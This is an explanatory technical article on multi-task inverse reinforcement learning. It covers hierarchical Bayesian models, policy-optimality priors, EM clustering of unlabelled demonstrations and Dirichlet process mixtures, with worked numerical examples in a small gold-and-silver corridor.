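# Multi-task inverse reinforcement learning: inferring several reward functions from demonstrations, and the limits of scale

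## What is multi-task inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each situation and action, and IRL looks for one under which the behaviour looks like a sensible way of collecting high numbers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns high reward. Multi-task IRL infers several reward functions together, because the recorded behaviour comes from different jobs or from people who want different things.

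Researchers call the observed person or machine the expert. The expert is assumed to act roughly well by some unknown standard, but needs no special skill. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses such as teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's flights and predicting taxi routes.

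The usual reason to infer an expert's rewards instead of copying their actions is that the rewards should stay the same when the surroundings change, while the expert's habits may not. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city that shuts down a train line. The commuters' old routes are a poor guide to their new ones, but a planner who knew how much each commuter cares about speed, cost and crowding could work out the new routes.

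### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

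The grid in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) is a convenient example. The states are cells, the actions are steps, and some cells hold gold, silver or lava. One person wants gold, one wants silver, and one wants both. All three feel the same way about lava.

A single corridor of five cells is enough for the arithmetic. The cells are numbered 1 to 5, with silver in cell 1 and gold in cell 5. Each walk starts in cell 3, every step succeeds, and the walk ends at the first metal reached. The gold-seeker gets a reward of 1 for stepping onto gold and 0 for anything else. The silver-seeker gets 1 for stepping onto silver and 0 for anything else, and the person who wants both gets 1 for either metal. We use $\gamma = 0.9$.

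The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In words, an action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. For the gold-seeker in cell 3, a step right gives no immediate reward but leaves her one step from the gold, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A step left delays the gold by two moves, because she has to come back, so its Q-value is 0.9³ = 0.729. Each Q-value depends on others, so an algorithm has to solve for all of them together. This computation, called planning, requires the reward function as an input.

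### Running the problem backwards

IRL replaces the reward function in the MDP with demonstrations. Researchers trace the problem to Russell's 1998 paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

That set is inconveniently large. It always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every Q-value is then zero, every action ties for best, and every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

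Ruling out that one degenerate answer doesn't help much. Suppose silver is also worth 0.5 to the gold-seeker. In cell 2 she could take the silver at once for 0.5, but walking to the gold is worth 0.81, so she heads for the gold. Her optimal policy is the same in every cell as if silver were worthless to her. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

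Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the optimal policy never changes under rescaling of the reward or potential shaping (adding the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one). Other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached. To break ties, Ng and Russell preferred the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

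### An expert who makes mistakes

Real people take wrong turns, and a theory that assumes perfect behaviour has no way to account for a single one. Most later work therefore assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(c\,Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(c\,Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

The constant $c$ measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. Ramachandran and Amir used a rule of this form when they introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, and *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) extended it to several tasks.

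The gold-seeker in cell 3 has Q-values of 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left. She steps right with probability 0.54 at $c = 1$ and 0.85 at $c = 10$, so she makes fewer errors when the stakes are higher. Cell 3 could also border on lava, where stepping in would end the walk with a reward of −1. If she had to choose between only the lava and the step towards gold, she would pick the lava 13% of the time at $c = 1$ and about six times in a billion at $c = 10$.

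Noise also gives the data some grip on the reward. Suppose the gold-seeker steps right on ten visits to cell 3. The all-zero reward makes each step a coin toss, so it gives the ten steps a probability of about 0.001. Her true reward, at $c = 10$, gives them about 0.19, which is roughly 190 times higher. Mistakes can be informative too. In cell 2, a gold-seeker who secretly values silver at 0.5 would take it about 4% of the time at $c = 10$, against 0.03% for one who does not care about silver. (This only helps if somebody records her in cell 2.)

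The formula requires an assumption about how people err. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on it as multiplying $c$ by ten, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has strong preferences or chooses carefully. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf themselves call the form "rather awkward and hard to justify" and offer an alternative.

A closely related model builds the noise into the Bellman equation itself:

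$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\text{soft}}(s'), \qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)$$

The expert then chooses action $a$ with probability $\exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s))$. The only change from the ordinary equation is that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. This "soft" version describes an expert who maximises return plus a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of her choices. Gleave and Toyer explain that the bonus lets an algorithm treat poor actions as random mistakes.

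With two actions worth 0.9 and 0.729, the ordinary maximum is 0.9 and the soft one about 1.51. If both values are ten times larger, the ordinary maximum is 9 and the soft one about 9.17, so the bonus matters less when the values are larger. The Boltzmann formula above scores each action as if the expert will act optimally afterwards, whereas the soft Q-value accounts for randomness in the expert's later actions.

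### Several rewards in one world

Let $R_1, \dots, R_M$ be reward functions over the same states, actions and dynamics, and let $D_m$ be the demonstrations that an expert produced while pursuing $R_m$. Each reward function is called a task. Multi-task IRL is the problem of inferring all $M$ reward functions from $D_1, \dots, D_M$. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf study the case with the least data, where each task has only one demonstration.

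Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf treat one agent performing a series of tasks as mathematically equivalent to several experts attempting the same task with different preferences. The gold-seeker and the silver-seeker could be two people, or one person who seeks gold on Monday and silver on Tuesday.

Real demonstrations may not divide neatly into one set per reward function. Arora and Doshi observe that drivers change their style before, at and after a merging lane, so one drive may involve several reward functions. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) consider an expert who switches between ways of solving one problem, such as sorting onions on a processing line, where the expert has more than one way of finding and removing the blemished ones.

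The mathematics depends on whether the demonstrations are labelled. In the labelled version, which Gleave and Habryka adopt, the labels identify which demonstrations share a task. In the unlabelled version, demonstrations of different tasks are mixed together. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) addresses the unlabelled version, so its algorithm has to cluster the trajectories as well as infer the reward functions behind them. Arora and Doshi include this clustering problem in their definition of multi-task IRL and allow the number of reward functions to be unknown too. In the corridor example, clustering is hard because a walk that ends at the gold could come from the gold-seeker or from the person who wants both.

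### Two shortcuts that fail

If the demonstrations are labeled by task, one could run a single-task algorithm $M$ times, once per task. Gleave and Habryka call this the naive solution and object to the amount of data it needs. If one task takes fifty demonstrations, a thousand tasks take fifty thousand, and human demonstrations are expensive to collect.

Coverage is another problem, and more demonstrations of the same kind may not fix it. A competent gold-seeker who starts in cell 3 hardly ever stands next to the silver, so her walks contain almost no evidence about what she would do there. Tran and colleagues describe a trade-off in which erratic experts visit more of the world than careful ones, but each of their choices reveals less about what they want. Fitting each task separately leaves every task with this problem.

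Joint inference can help because the tasks usually have something in common. Someone who never passes near lava gives no evidence of how much she minds it, but other people's detours around lava can provide some if people tend to feel similarly about it. Gleave and Habryka concede that if the reward functions are unrelated, no method does better than solving each task separately. Every multi-task method therefore needs some assumption about how the rewards resemble one another.

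The opposite shortcut is to pool all the demonstrations and fit a single reward function. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, note that most earlier algorithms assumed a single reward function behind the data, and that real data rarely fit this assumption. If we pool flawless walks by the gold-seeker and the silver-seeker, all starting in cell 3, half go right and half go left. A reward of 1 for either metal makes every step optimal, so it fits the data very well, but it is wrong about both people. It describes the third person, who wants both metals, even if no such person exists.

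Adding demonstrations from more tasks can worsen the performance of a model that assumes a common reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested such a model on randomly generated MDPs, with one fifty-step demonstration per task. Its performance slowly deteriorated as they added tasks, while that of their multi-task model improved.

### Scoring an inferred reward

To measure how wrong the pooled reward is, we can compare how much reward its policy obtains with how much the true reward's policy obtains, as Arora and Doshi recommend. Comparing the two reward functions number by number is not much use, since doubling every reward changes all the numbers but not the behaviour. Arora and Doshi also reject counting the states in which two policies disagree, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the whole task.

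The usual score of this kind is the expected value difference. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, compute it by finding the optimal policy for the inferred reward, measuring its return under the true reward, and subtracting that from the best return available:

$$\text{EVD} = V^{\pi^*, R^*} - V^{\hat{\pi}, R^*}$$

Here $R^*$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ is its optimal policy, $\hat{\pi}$ is the optimal policy for the inferred reward, and $V^{\pi,R}$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. Zero is a perfect score. If a method produces a distribution over rewards, one can score samples from it, as *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does.

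If a robot fetching metal for the gold-seeker acts on the pooled reward and starts in cell 2, it takes the silver next to it. The gold-seeker gets 0 when she could have had 0.81, so the expected value difference is 0.81. From cell 3 the two directions tie, and if the robot chooses by coin toss, she loses 0.45 on average. The person who wants both metals loses nothing from any starting cell when the robot serves them. Gleave and Habryka found the same pattern in their full grid, where pooled training did well for the person who wants both and never earned a positive return for either of the others.

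Computing this score requires the true reward, so researchers can use it only where they wrote that reward themselves, typically in simulation. The score also depends on the environment. For example, an algorithm might infer that silver is worth 0.5 to the gold-seeker when it is worth nothing. In the five-cell corridor, the optimal policy is the same either way, so the expected value difference is zero from every cell. In a longer corridor, where the gold lies eight steps from the cell beside the silver, the gold is worth only 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, from that cell. A robot that starts there and acts on the inferred reward takes the silver, and the gold-seeker loses the full 0.48. Levine and colleagues guard against this by scoring each learned reward in four additional random environments as well as the one that produced the demonstrations.

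## How does a hierarchical Bayesian model infer several rewards together?

Bayesian IRL assigns each candidate reward function a probability and updates the probabilities as demonstrations come in. A hierarchical version adds a higher level that describes what people in a population tend to want. This description is also uncertain, so evidence about one person's reward can change it and, in turn, our beliefs about everyone else's rewards.

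### One task

The single-task model, which Ramachandran and Amir set out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has two ingredients. The prior $P(R)$ is the probability of a reward function before anyone has watched the expert. The likelihood is the probability that an expert with that reward would have acted as she did. Multiplying them gives the posterior, which is the probability of the reward function once the demonstrations $D$ are in:

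$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp\left(c\,Q^*_R(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(c\,Q^*_R(s,a')\right)}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side must still be divided by its total over all reward functions. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps together is valid only if the expert is trying to collect reward rather than explore, and follows one policy throughout. A commuter who is still learning her way around town breaks both conditions, because she explores and changes her policy as she learns.

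The formula above follows *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2014) in dividing by the sum over actions at every step. Ramachandran and Amir absorbed those sums into one overall constant, a choice that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) called ad hoc in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. The sums depend on the reward function, so without them a reward can score well just by making every Q-value large. In the five-cell corridor, a reward of 1 for every step would score higher than the gold-seeker's true reward, whatever path she took.

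The prior encodes knowledge about the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when only the range of the rewards is known, and one concentrated near zero when most states probably have negligible rewards. For problems with a few goal states, they suggest a prior with peaks at the low and high ends. In their simulated adventure games, similar situations tend to have similar rewards, and a prior that included this correlation did significantly better than the uninformed priors.

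Suppose the person in the corridor wants gold, silver, or both. Each possibility has a prior probability of one third, and $c = 10$. She walks from cell 3 straight to the gold. A gold-seeker would do this with probability 0.74, a person who wants both with probability 0.43, and a silver-seeker about once in 20,000 walks. The posterior is therefore 0.63 for gold, 0.37 for both, and almost zero for silver.

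A robot that has to act for her needs a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that does best on average over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. This holds because the return of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. Here the mean reward is 1 for gold and 0.37 for silver. In cell 2 the robot should walk on to the gold, which is worth 0.81 from there. It should take the silver only if the probability that she wants both rises above 0.81.

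This guarantee holds only on average, so it can fail in a particular case. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, where one action tends to move right and the other always returns to the left end. The true reward is 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 in between. The data contain the optimal action for every state, only the two end rewards are unknown, and the prior is centred on their true values. Even so, the optimal policy for the posterior mean picks the wrong action at the left end, while the single most probable reward function gives the right policy everywhere. This happens because very many reward functions that contradict the data each have a small probability, and together they shift the mean enough to change the policy.

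### A level above the tasks

With several tasks, one could write down a separate prior for each and apply the formula $M$ times. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead treat the prior itself as something to learn. Their hierarchy describes how the data came about in four steps:

1. A hyperprior $\eta$, which the researcher chooses, gives a probability to each possible distribution $\psi$ over reward functions. One such distribution describes the population.
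2. Each task's reward $R_m$ is an independent draw from $\psi$.
3. Each task has a policy $\pi_m$ that depends on its reward.
4. The policy generates the demonstrations $D_m$, the only part that anyone observes.

Running this backwards gives a joint posterior over the population and all the rewards:

$$P(\psi, R_1, \dots, R_M \mid D_1, \dots, D_M) \;\propto\; \eta(\psi) \prod_{m=1}^{M} \psi(R_m)\, P(D_m \mid R_m)$$

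(The full model also has a shared distribution for how carefully people choose, which the formula leaves out.)

To see how evidence about one person can inform our beliefs about another, suppose everyone in a town wants either only gold or both metals. Either 80% or 20% of the people want only gold, and we think the two proportions are equally likely. These equal probabilities are the hyperprior. Before we see any data, the probability that a resident, Ben, wants only gold is 0.5.

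Now suppose another resident, Ann, is recorded stepping away from the silver in cell 2. At $c = 10$ a gold-seeker almost always does this, while a person who wants both does it 13% of the time. Ann is probably a gold-seeker, so the town probably has many of them, and the probability that the town is 80% gold-seekers rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The probability that Ben is a gold-seeker rises to 0.64, even though he hasn't been recorded yet. If he then takes one step right from cell 3, that probability rises to 0.75, compared with 0.63 without Ann's step.

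We can learn about Ben from Ann's behavior only because we are unsure what share of the town seeks gold. If we knew the share was 80%, the probability that Ben is a gold-seeker would start at 0.80 whatever Ann did. The same is true in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's equations, where the posterior splits into a separate factor for each task once the shared distribution is fixed.

An alternative called empirical Bayes picks the single population that fits the data best and then treats it as known. After Ann's one step, it would pick the 80% town and put Ben at 0.80. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf keep the whole posterior over populations, which makes the inference more cautious when there are few tasks.

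### Drawing rewards and checking them against the data

The first of their two models, the reward-policy prior, fills in the hierarchy with the Boltzmann formula, also known as softmax. Each task gets a reward function and its own constant $c$, which together determine a policy. The simplest algorithm for it is a form of guessing and checking:

1. Draw a population from the hyperprior. It consists of a distribution over rewards and a distribution over $c$.
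2. For each task, draw a reward and a value of $c$ from that population.
3. Compute the optimal Q-values for each reward, and from them the softmax policy.
4. Find the probability that each policy gives to its task's demonstration, and multiply these probabilities across the tasks. The product is the weight of the whole draw.
5. Repeat $K$ times, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and use them to average each task's reward.

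Suppose the gold-seeker and the silver-seeker each demonstrate one flawless walk from cell 3, with $c = 10$ throughout. One draw assigns "gold only" to the first person and "silver only" to the second, so its weight is 0.74 × 0.74, or 0.54. Another draw assigns "both metals" to both people, and its weight is 0.43 × 0.43, or 0.19. After rescaling, the weights are 0.74 and 0.26. The estimate for the gold-seeker is then 1 for gold and 0.26 for silver, and the silver-seeker's is the reverse. A model with one common reward cannot produce the first draw, because that draw gives the two people different rewards. The best draw it can produce is "both metals", the pooled answer, which is wrong about each of them.

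Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf require the rewards in this model to be non-negative and to add up to 1 across the states. The example kept the old scale for simplicity. Under this constraint a reward can't be rescaled, so strong preferences can be distinguished from careful choices. The distribution over rewards is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of positive numbers with a fixed total. It has one parameter per state. The relative sizes of the parameters determine which states tend to be valuable, and their sum determines how much the tasks differ from one another. With a hyperprior over these parameters, we can infer from the data both what people typically want and how much they vary.

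Step 4 is the weak point because each draw has to suit every task at once. If one draw in ten suits any given task, and the tasks are independent, only one in $10^{20}$ suits twenty tasks together. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also use a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which moves through the possible rewards by proposing a change and then accepting or rejecting it. This sampler also requires a lot of computation.

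### Inferring policies first

In Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's other model, the policy-optimality prior, the modeller states how close to optimal the expert probably is. They find this more natural than specifying how people make mistakes.

The procedure starts with the policy and ignores rewards altogether. A policy is plausible if it gives high probability to the recorded actions, and a prior over policies covers the states that the data miss. The algorithm draws $K$ policies from the resulting posterior. For each sampled policy $\pi_i$ and each candidate reward $R_j$, it then computes the most value that the policy loses from any starting state:

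$$\ell_{ij} = \max_s \left[ V^*_{R_j}(s) - V^{\pi_i}_{R_j}(s) \right]$$

Here $V^*_{R_j}(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$ under reward $R_j$, and $V^{\pi_i}_{R_j}(s)$ is the return of the sampled policy $\pi_i$. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal for a reward if the loss is below $\varepsilon$. For a given $\varepsilon$, the model spreads its probability over all the rewards for which the policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal, evenly unless the researcher has reason to weight some more heavily. It then averages over $\varepsilon$, using a prior that favours small values, and over the sampled policies.

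The policy that steps right in every cell of the corridor is optimal for a gold-seeker, so its loss is 0. For someone who wants both metals, the loss is 0.19, because in cell 2 the policy passes up an immediate 1 for gold worth 0.81. For a silver-seeker, the loss is 1. Suppose the probability that $\varepsilon$ lies below $x$ is $1 - e^{-10x}$. With probability 0.85, $\varepsilon$ is below 0.19 and only the gold-seeker's reward qualifies. With probability 0.15, it lies between 0.19 and 1, and "gold only" and "both metals" split that probability equally. The totals are 0.93 for gold, 0.07 for both, and almost 0 for silver.

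That calculation assumes we know what she does in cell 2. If nobody has recorded her there, we have to rely on the prior over policies. If half the sampled policies take the silver in cell 2 and the policies are otherwise the same, the probabilities become 0.46 for gold and 0.54 for both. States missing from the demonstrations are as much of a problem here as in the reward-policy model.

When there are several tasks, the algorithm draws a policy distribution and a set of weights over the candidate rewards from the hyperprior, and all the tasks share them. For each task, it then updates the shared policy distribution on that task's demonstration and draws a policy from the result.

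### How many sampled policies are enough?

For the policy-optimality model, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the error that comes from using $K$ sampled policies instead of the full posterior. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V_R - \hat{V}_R \rVert_\infty \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}} \left( 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln K} \right)$$

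The left-hand side is the expected error in the estimated values, measured at the worst state. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $K = 10{,}000$ policies, the fraction in front is $1/(0.05 \times 100) = 0.2$ and the bracket is about 3.52, so the bound is about 0.70. Values can be as large as $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so the expected error is at most about 3.5% of the range. With only 100 policies the bound is 6.1, which is too loose to be much use. With a million it is 0.08.

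The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many bounded random quantities is likely to be from its expected value. The published proof applies the inequality to one state at a time but gives the result for the worst state, which strictly requires an extra allowance for the number of states. With 100 states, this raises 0.70 to about 0.83, so the correction is small.

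The bound covers only sampling error. If the gold-seeker never goes near the silver, her reward for silver remains uncertain even under the exact posterior, and sampling more policies won't reduce that uncertainty.

The theorem also requires a finite set of candidate rewards, and even a finite set can be too large to compute with. A problem with 100 states and ten possible reward levels per state already has $10^{100}$ candidates. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the bound, so 10,000 policies would in principle still be enough. But the algorithm has to compute a loss for every pair of policy and reward, which would mean $10^{104}$ losses.

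For larger or infinite sets of rewards, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf draw a manageable number from a prior and run the same procedure on those. They acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply in the infinite case. Covering the space of rewards with a fine grid and assuming that similar rewards lead to similar values could perhaps extend it, but they do not do this.

### What the experiments compared

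Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf first used the Chain task with a discount of 0.95. This is a standard problem with five states in a row. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that still explored 1% of the time, so it did not follow the softmax form that the reward-policy model assumes.

In a single-task version with demonstrations of 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the policy-optimality model consistently beat an imitator given the same data. The guess-and-check version of the reward-policy model converged slowly, because small differences between random draws compound over long demonstrations. If one draw gives each recorded action a probability just 1% lower than another draw does, its weight after 1,000 steps is about 23,000 times smaller, so nearly all the weight falls on a few draws. The policy-optimality model avoids this by sampling policies that already fit the data, though each sample takes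 a constant factor longer to process.

To test the sharing of information, they divided a total of ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. The reward-policy model's advantage over the imitator grew with the number of tasks, as one would hope with a shared prior. But an imitator is a weak baseline when each task has only one demonstration. A comparison with single-task Bayesian IRL, run separately on each task, would have been more informative.

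The larger experiment used randomly generated decision processes. In the original design by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, each of four actions leads to a random state in its own subset containing a quarter of the states, and these subsets may overlap. For the multi-task version, the researchers drew the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution at random and then drew each task's reward from that distribution. Each of the 20 tasks had one 50-step demonstration from a softmax expert with $c$ between 2 and 8. The score was the total value that the inferred policies lost compared with the optimal ones, averaged over 100 runs.

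Even a flat Bayesian model, with no hierarchy, produced policies that outperformed the demonstrators. This is possible because the demonstrators make random mistakes that a robot need not repeat. At $c = 10$, the gold-seeker turns the wrong way in cell 3 about 15% of the time, but a robot that has inferred her reward can turn the correct way every time. The hierarchical model, with the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, clearly outperformed the flat model.

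With $c$ fixed at 8, the hierarchical model's lead over the flat model grew as the researchers added tasks. This was partly because the flat model, which assumes a common reward for all the demonstrations, got worse. The hierarchical model also improved, which suggests that it was learning the population. Conditions favoured it, however, since the rewards came from the kind of hierarchy it assumes and the experts chose by the formula it uses.

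Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) later tested inferring policies first in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, which studies agents who act in groups and may care about one another's rewards. Their method infers the agents' policies, then gives more weight to rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. In random games with three players and 512 states, it estimated each agent's concern for others with an error of 0.024, compared with 0.040 for a Boltzmann-type posterior, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The policy-first method had the lower error even though the simulated agents chose actions as the Boltzmann model assumes.

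That result depends heavily on how one measures "nearly optimal". In the successful version, Villin and Dimitrakakis measured how far each policy was from a softmax response to the other players, so they still relied on the softmax. When they instead measured how much value an agent could gain by changing its policy, which is closer to the 2011 definition of $\varepsilon$-optimality, the error was 0.392.

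### When the tasks have little in common

The hierarchy assumes that all the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, so every pair of tasks is equally closely related before any data arrive. If commuters from the same street have similar tastes, the model can't represent that without another level. Tran and colleagues instead use no shared prior and assume that the experts' policies are combinations of a few common patterns.

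If the tasks are unrelated, a flexible hyperprior limits the error caused by inferring their rewards together. The posterior shifts towards populations in which people vary a lot, so each person's prior becomes wide and the model treats the tasks almost separately. But estimating how much people vary takes a fair number of tasks. With only two or three, the estimate depends mostly on the researcher's choice of hyperprior.

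Sharing can also do harm. Suppose Ben has moved to the town from elsewhere and wants both metals. After ten residents have behaved like Ann, the model gives a probability of 0.80 that he is a gold-seeker. He then steps right from cell 3, as he would half the time, and the probability rises to 0.87. One step onto the silver from cell 2 would then correct the mistake, making the odds about 420 to 1 that he wants both. Until somebody records such a step, the model attributes his neighbours' preferences to him. The risk is greatest for the people with the least data, whom sharing is supposed to help.

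Other kinds of transfer between tasks have the same problem. Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) warn in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* that transfer can make performance worse if the tasks are too dissimilar. The challenge, they say, is to detect this with very little data from the new task.

The shape of the shared distribution also matters. If half a town loves gold and the other half loves silver, a distribution with a single peak in the middle pulls the estimates for people with little data towards an average that fits nobody, much as pooling does. A distribution with several peaks fits the town better, and researchers often build one with a Dirichlet process, which lets them infer the number of groups from the data.

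## What if the demonstrations are not labelled by task?

The hierarchical model requires a task label for each demonstration, and often nobody has recorded one. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a train station, where travellers buy tickets and walk to their trains while other people wait in a visible place to pick someone up. A camera records everyone's movements but not their purposes, so we know neither which recordings share a purpose nor what the rewards are. If we knew the groups, we could run single-task IRL on each one, and if we knew the rewards, we could assign each demonstration to the reward that makes it most probable.

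Most methods assume that each demonstration follows a single reward throughout, and they use this consistency as evidence for separate groups. Suppose equal numbers of gold-seekers and silver-seekers walk the corridor from cell 3, with $c = 10$, and each recording contains one direct walk. A model with the two correct groups gives each walk a probability of 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37. A model with one group of people who want both metals gives it 0.43, so the wrong model fits better. If each recording instead contains two walks by the same person to the same metal, the two-group model gives it 0.27 and the one-group model 0.19, and the two-group model's relative advantage grows with longer recordings.

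### Assign, refit, repeat

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the labels. The researcher chooses the number of groups $K$, and the algorithm starts with $K$ random reward functions. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Calculate the probability $z_{ij}$ that demonstration $i$ belongs to group $j$. This is proportional to the group's current share of the data, $\rho_j$, times the probability of the demonstration under the group's policy $\pi_j$:

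$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a) \in D_i} \pi_j(a \mid s)}{\sum_{k} \rho_k \prod_{(s,a) \in D_i} \pi_k(a \mid s)}$$

2. Set each share $\rho_j$ to the average of $z_{ij}$ over the demonstrations, and refit each group's reward by single-task IRL, with demonstration $i$ counting with weight $z_{ij}$.

For the refit, they write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as "stepped onto gold", and adjust the weights by gradient ascent to make the demonstrations more probable.

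Suppose there are six recordings of two walks each, three with both walks ending at gold and three with both ending at silver. Group A starts with the reward "gold only", group B with "both metals", and each has a share of one half. A gold recording has probability 0.54 under A and 0.19 under B, so it belongs to A with probability 0.74. The silver recordings belong almost entirely to B, which therefore has three silver recordings and about a quarter of each gold one. If we keep B's reward for silver at 1, the best fit lowers its reward for gold to about 0.89. That small change is enough to raise the probability that a gold recording belongs to A to 0.90 in the next round. Further rounds keep lowering B's reward for gold.

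A poor random start can leave EM stuck at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit but a very different grouping would. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) instead starts EM from a clustering of the demonstrations by their features, and proves that this start already gives nearly optimal rewards if the behaviours are well enough separated.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested EM on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles. One expert avoided the puddles on the way to the goal and the other ignored them. With $K$ set to 5, EM grouped all twelve demonstrations sensibly. It produced two distinct policies and three copies, so the extra groups did no harm, although the researchers had to match the groups to the experts by hand. One route was consistent with both experts, and after the first round EM gave it a 0.3 probability of coming from the expert who avoided puddles.

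The learned groups can also help make predictions from a new demonstration. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute the probability that the demonstration belongs to each group, average the groups' rewards using those probabilities as weights, and plan with the averaged reward. In a driving simulator, a person imitated four kinds of driver, including one who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. For a new drive in that style, predictions were better with EM than with the new drive alone or with all the drives pooled.

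### Letting the number of groups vary

EM needs a value for $K$ and assumes that a new demonstration comes from one of the existing groups. Choi and Kim remove both restrictions with a Dirichlet process mixture, a model with no upper limit on the number of groups. Before looking at what demonstration $m$ contains, the model assigns it to a group with probability

$$P(\text{group } k) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} n_k & \text{for an existing group with } n_k \text{ other demonstrations} \\ \alpha & \text{for a new group} \end{cases}$$

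Large groups therefore attract more members, and a larger $\alpha$ makes new groups more common. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after an imaginary restaurant where newcomers tend to join busier tables.

Choi and Kim's sampler visits the demonstrations in turn. It proposes a group for each one by this rule, and if the proposal is a new group, it draws a reward for it from the prior. It then accepts the move with probability

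$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{P(D_m \mid R_{\text{proposed}})}{P(D_m \mid R_{\text{current}})}\right)$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and one of the six people recorded in the corridor walks to the silver twice and is currently in the "both metals" group. Of the other five people, three are in the "gold only" group and two are in the "both metals" group. The sampler proposes the gold group with probability 3/6, but the recording is about 90 million times less probable under that reward, so the sampler almost certainly rejects the move. It proposes the current group with probability 2/6, which changes nothing. It proposes a new group with probability 1/6. If the new reward is "silver only", the recording's probability rises from 0.19 to 0.54 and the sampler accepts.

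This last move happens only if the sampler happens to draw a suitable reward from the prior. If "gold only", "silver only" and "both metals" are the only possibilities and equally likely, the move occurs on about one visit in eighteen. With many features, a random draw is much less likely to fit.

After a pass through the demonstrations, the sampler improves each group's reward. It could propose a random change, but Choi and Kim use the gradient to push the proposal towards rewards that fit better:

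$$R^* = R + \frac{\tau^2}{2} \nabla \log f(R) + \tau\,\epsilon$$

Here $f(R)$ is the prior probability of the reward times the probability of the group's demonstrations, $\tau$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. A Metropolis–Hastings test then accepts or rejects $R^*$, correcting for the push. Each update is a single step, whereas EM runs a full single-task IRL algorithm for every group in every round. In Choi and Kim's timing test, their sampler converged much faster than EM.

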